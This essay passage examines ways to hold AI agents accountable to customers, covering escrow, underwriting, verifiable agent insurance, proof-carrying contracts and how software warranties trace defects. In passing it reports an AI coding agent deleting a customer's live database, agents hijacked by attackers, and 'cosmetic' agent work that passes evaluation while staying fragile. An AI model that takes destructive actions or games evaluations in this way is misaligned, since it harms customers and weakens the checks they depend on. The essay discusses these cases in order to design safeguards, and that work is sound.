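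Escrow isn't enough when an agent handles a customer's own money, because the possible loss is much larger than the fee. For those jobs the proposal adds an underwriter, a company that takes on the risk for a premium. The agent's provider may also have to put up collateral, which it loses if the job goes wrong. In one example, a customer asks an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The fee is $2, the premium is 20 cents and the collateral is $1. If the agent loses the $10, the collateral covers $1 and the underwriter pays the other $9. The customer is well protected, but the provider loses only its fee and $1, so it has less reason to be careful than if it had to repay the full $10.

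The simulation covered 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15 per cent. When the underwriter judged risks perfectly and charged only enough to cover its expected losses, customers insured about 45 per cent of jobs and their losses fell by 61 per cent, but the underwriter still became insolvent. When it charged twice as much, it stayed solvent, but customers insured only 13 per cent of jobs and their losses fell by 24 per cent. These figures depend on assumptions about how customers and providers behave, so they illustrate the trade-off and don't predict a real market.

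An underwriter that failed to spot any of the risky jobs attracted the most customers. Its premiums were so low that they bought cover for 82 per cent of jobs, and it made by far the largest losses. A popular guarantee may therefore be one that its provider can't afford to honour.

For ordinary work such as writing a report or a program, escrow mainly moves payment from before the evaluation to after it. Work that only looks good still earns the full fee if it passes. Escrow acts as a warranty only if the contract holds back some of the money after the evaluation, as British building contracts do.

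### Insurance against broken promises

Today, customers whose agents cause damage depend largely on the seller's terms and goodwill. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites business terms from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 that limited liability to 12 months of fees, with some exceptions. When an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database, the chief executive promised a refund, but nothing obliged him to.

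Their system, published in October 2026, would make payment automatic. A provider promises that its agent will follow a rule a program can check, such as emailing only people on a list, and deposits money to back the promise. Software keeps a signed record of what the agent does. A customer who thinks the agent has broken the rule posts a bond and makes a claim, and an independent verifier checks the record. The customer wins if the provider has altered the record or doesn't produce it within three days, because otherwise a provider could avoid paying by losing the evidence.

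The system is a working prototype. In tests on recorded agent runs, it detected a violation in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8 per cent when the agents kept better records. It raised false alarms in about 7 per cent of clean runs.

Detection rates varied widely around the average. The prototype caught 93 per cent of violations in tests where an attacker tried to hijack the agent, but only 18 per cent in customer-service tasks. Many of the customer-service rules depended on what a customer had agreed to in conversation, which the original records didn't capture in a form a program could check. With better records, the prototype caught 60 per cent. In the repair example, if only 18 per cent of defects were detected, a warranty would make sound work worth only about $7 more per job.

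The insurance covers only broken rules, so it wouldn't cover poor work such as a library with dead code if the agent kept its promises about emails and payments. Customers must also make a claim within 30 days after the record of a session closes, so the system has its own deadline and would miss many defects that take longer to appear. If one fault affects many customers at once, the deposit may run out, and later claims must wait until someone adds money. A dishonest provider could also make its agent break a rule in the provider's own sessions and claim the deposit before real customers did.

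### Payment on proof

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes preventing breaches so that there is less to compensate. The customer and the seller write their agreement in a formal language. The agent must supply a mathematical proof that each action keeps to the agreement, and a separate program checks the proof before allowing the action.

In one example, a travel agency's AI agent arranges a three-night trip for a family. It can spend up to 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 and send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agency gets 300 euros from escrow once the agent proves that it has a visa and confirmed bookings for every night. If the agent can't prove this within 30 days, the family gets the money back. Neither side can change its mind about the payment afterwards.

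Ciliberto and colleagues proved that even a malicious agent can't break the agreement if the system describes its tools accurately and the agent can't get around the checks. They checked the theory in the proof language Lean but left its practical use for later work.

Unlike a test, a proof can cover everything the contract requires, but the contract may still omit something the customer wants. It might require a flight and a hotel, for example, without requiring their dates to match. The hotel ratings in the example come from an AI model, which a flattering description could mislead. The contract must also specify whether "confirmed" means that the hotel once issued a confirmation or that it is still holding the room. Only the second meaning protects a family whose hotel cancels after the agency has been paid, and no proof at the time of payment can guarantee what the hotel will do later.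 Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that deposits or insurance might cover such failures, but they don't design a scheme.

### When other people have changed the code

Of the four conditions for a remedy, tracing the defect to its cause is probably the hardest for a software warranty to meet. Suppose a program fails six months after an agent repaired it, and people and other agents have made 40 changes since. The seller can reasonably argue that one of those changes caused the failure.

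Keeping copies of the program from before and after the repair settles the simpler cases. The customer writes a test that reproduces the failure and runs it on both copies. If the program worked before the repair and failed immediately after it, the seller is responsible. If it still worked after the repair, the customer can test the version halfway through the 40 changes and keep halving the remaining range. This finds the change that triggered the failure in about six tests.

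However, the change that triggered the failure may have been good work that exposed a fragile repair, as happened with the narrow fix to the scheduling program. To find out, the customer can replace the original repair with a sound one and apply the same 40 changes. If the failure disappears, the original repair was at fault. Another AI agent could write the replacement cheaply, but the customer and the seller would have to agree that it was sound.

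A warranty that covered only failures in the delivered copy would be easy to administer, but it would exclude fragile work that passes at delivery and fails later. A warranty that lapsed when anyone edited the program would be worse, since most programs change constantly. A better compromise is longer cover for components that customers can use but not edit, like the sealed parts inside an appliance.

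When the cause of a fault remains unclear, the contract should usually favour the customer. Suppose the seller pays for every defect in its own work and also, by mistake, for faults that other people caused in 10 per cent of all jobs. Its warranty payments then average $80 on cosmetic jobs and $40 on sound ones, so sound work still saves it $40. The mistaken payments cost the seller $20 per job, which it will probably add to the price. Stricter tracing that misses 40 per cent of real defects would reduce the saving from sound work to $24. The generous rule stops working well if customers become careless because they expect the seller to pay for their mistakes, so the seller might reasonably ask them to pay a small part of each claim.
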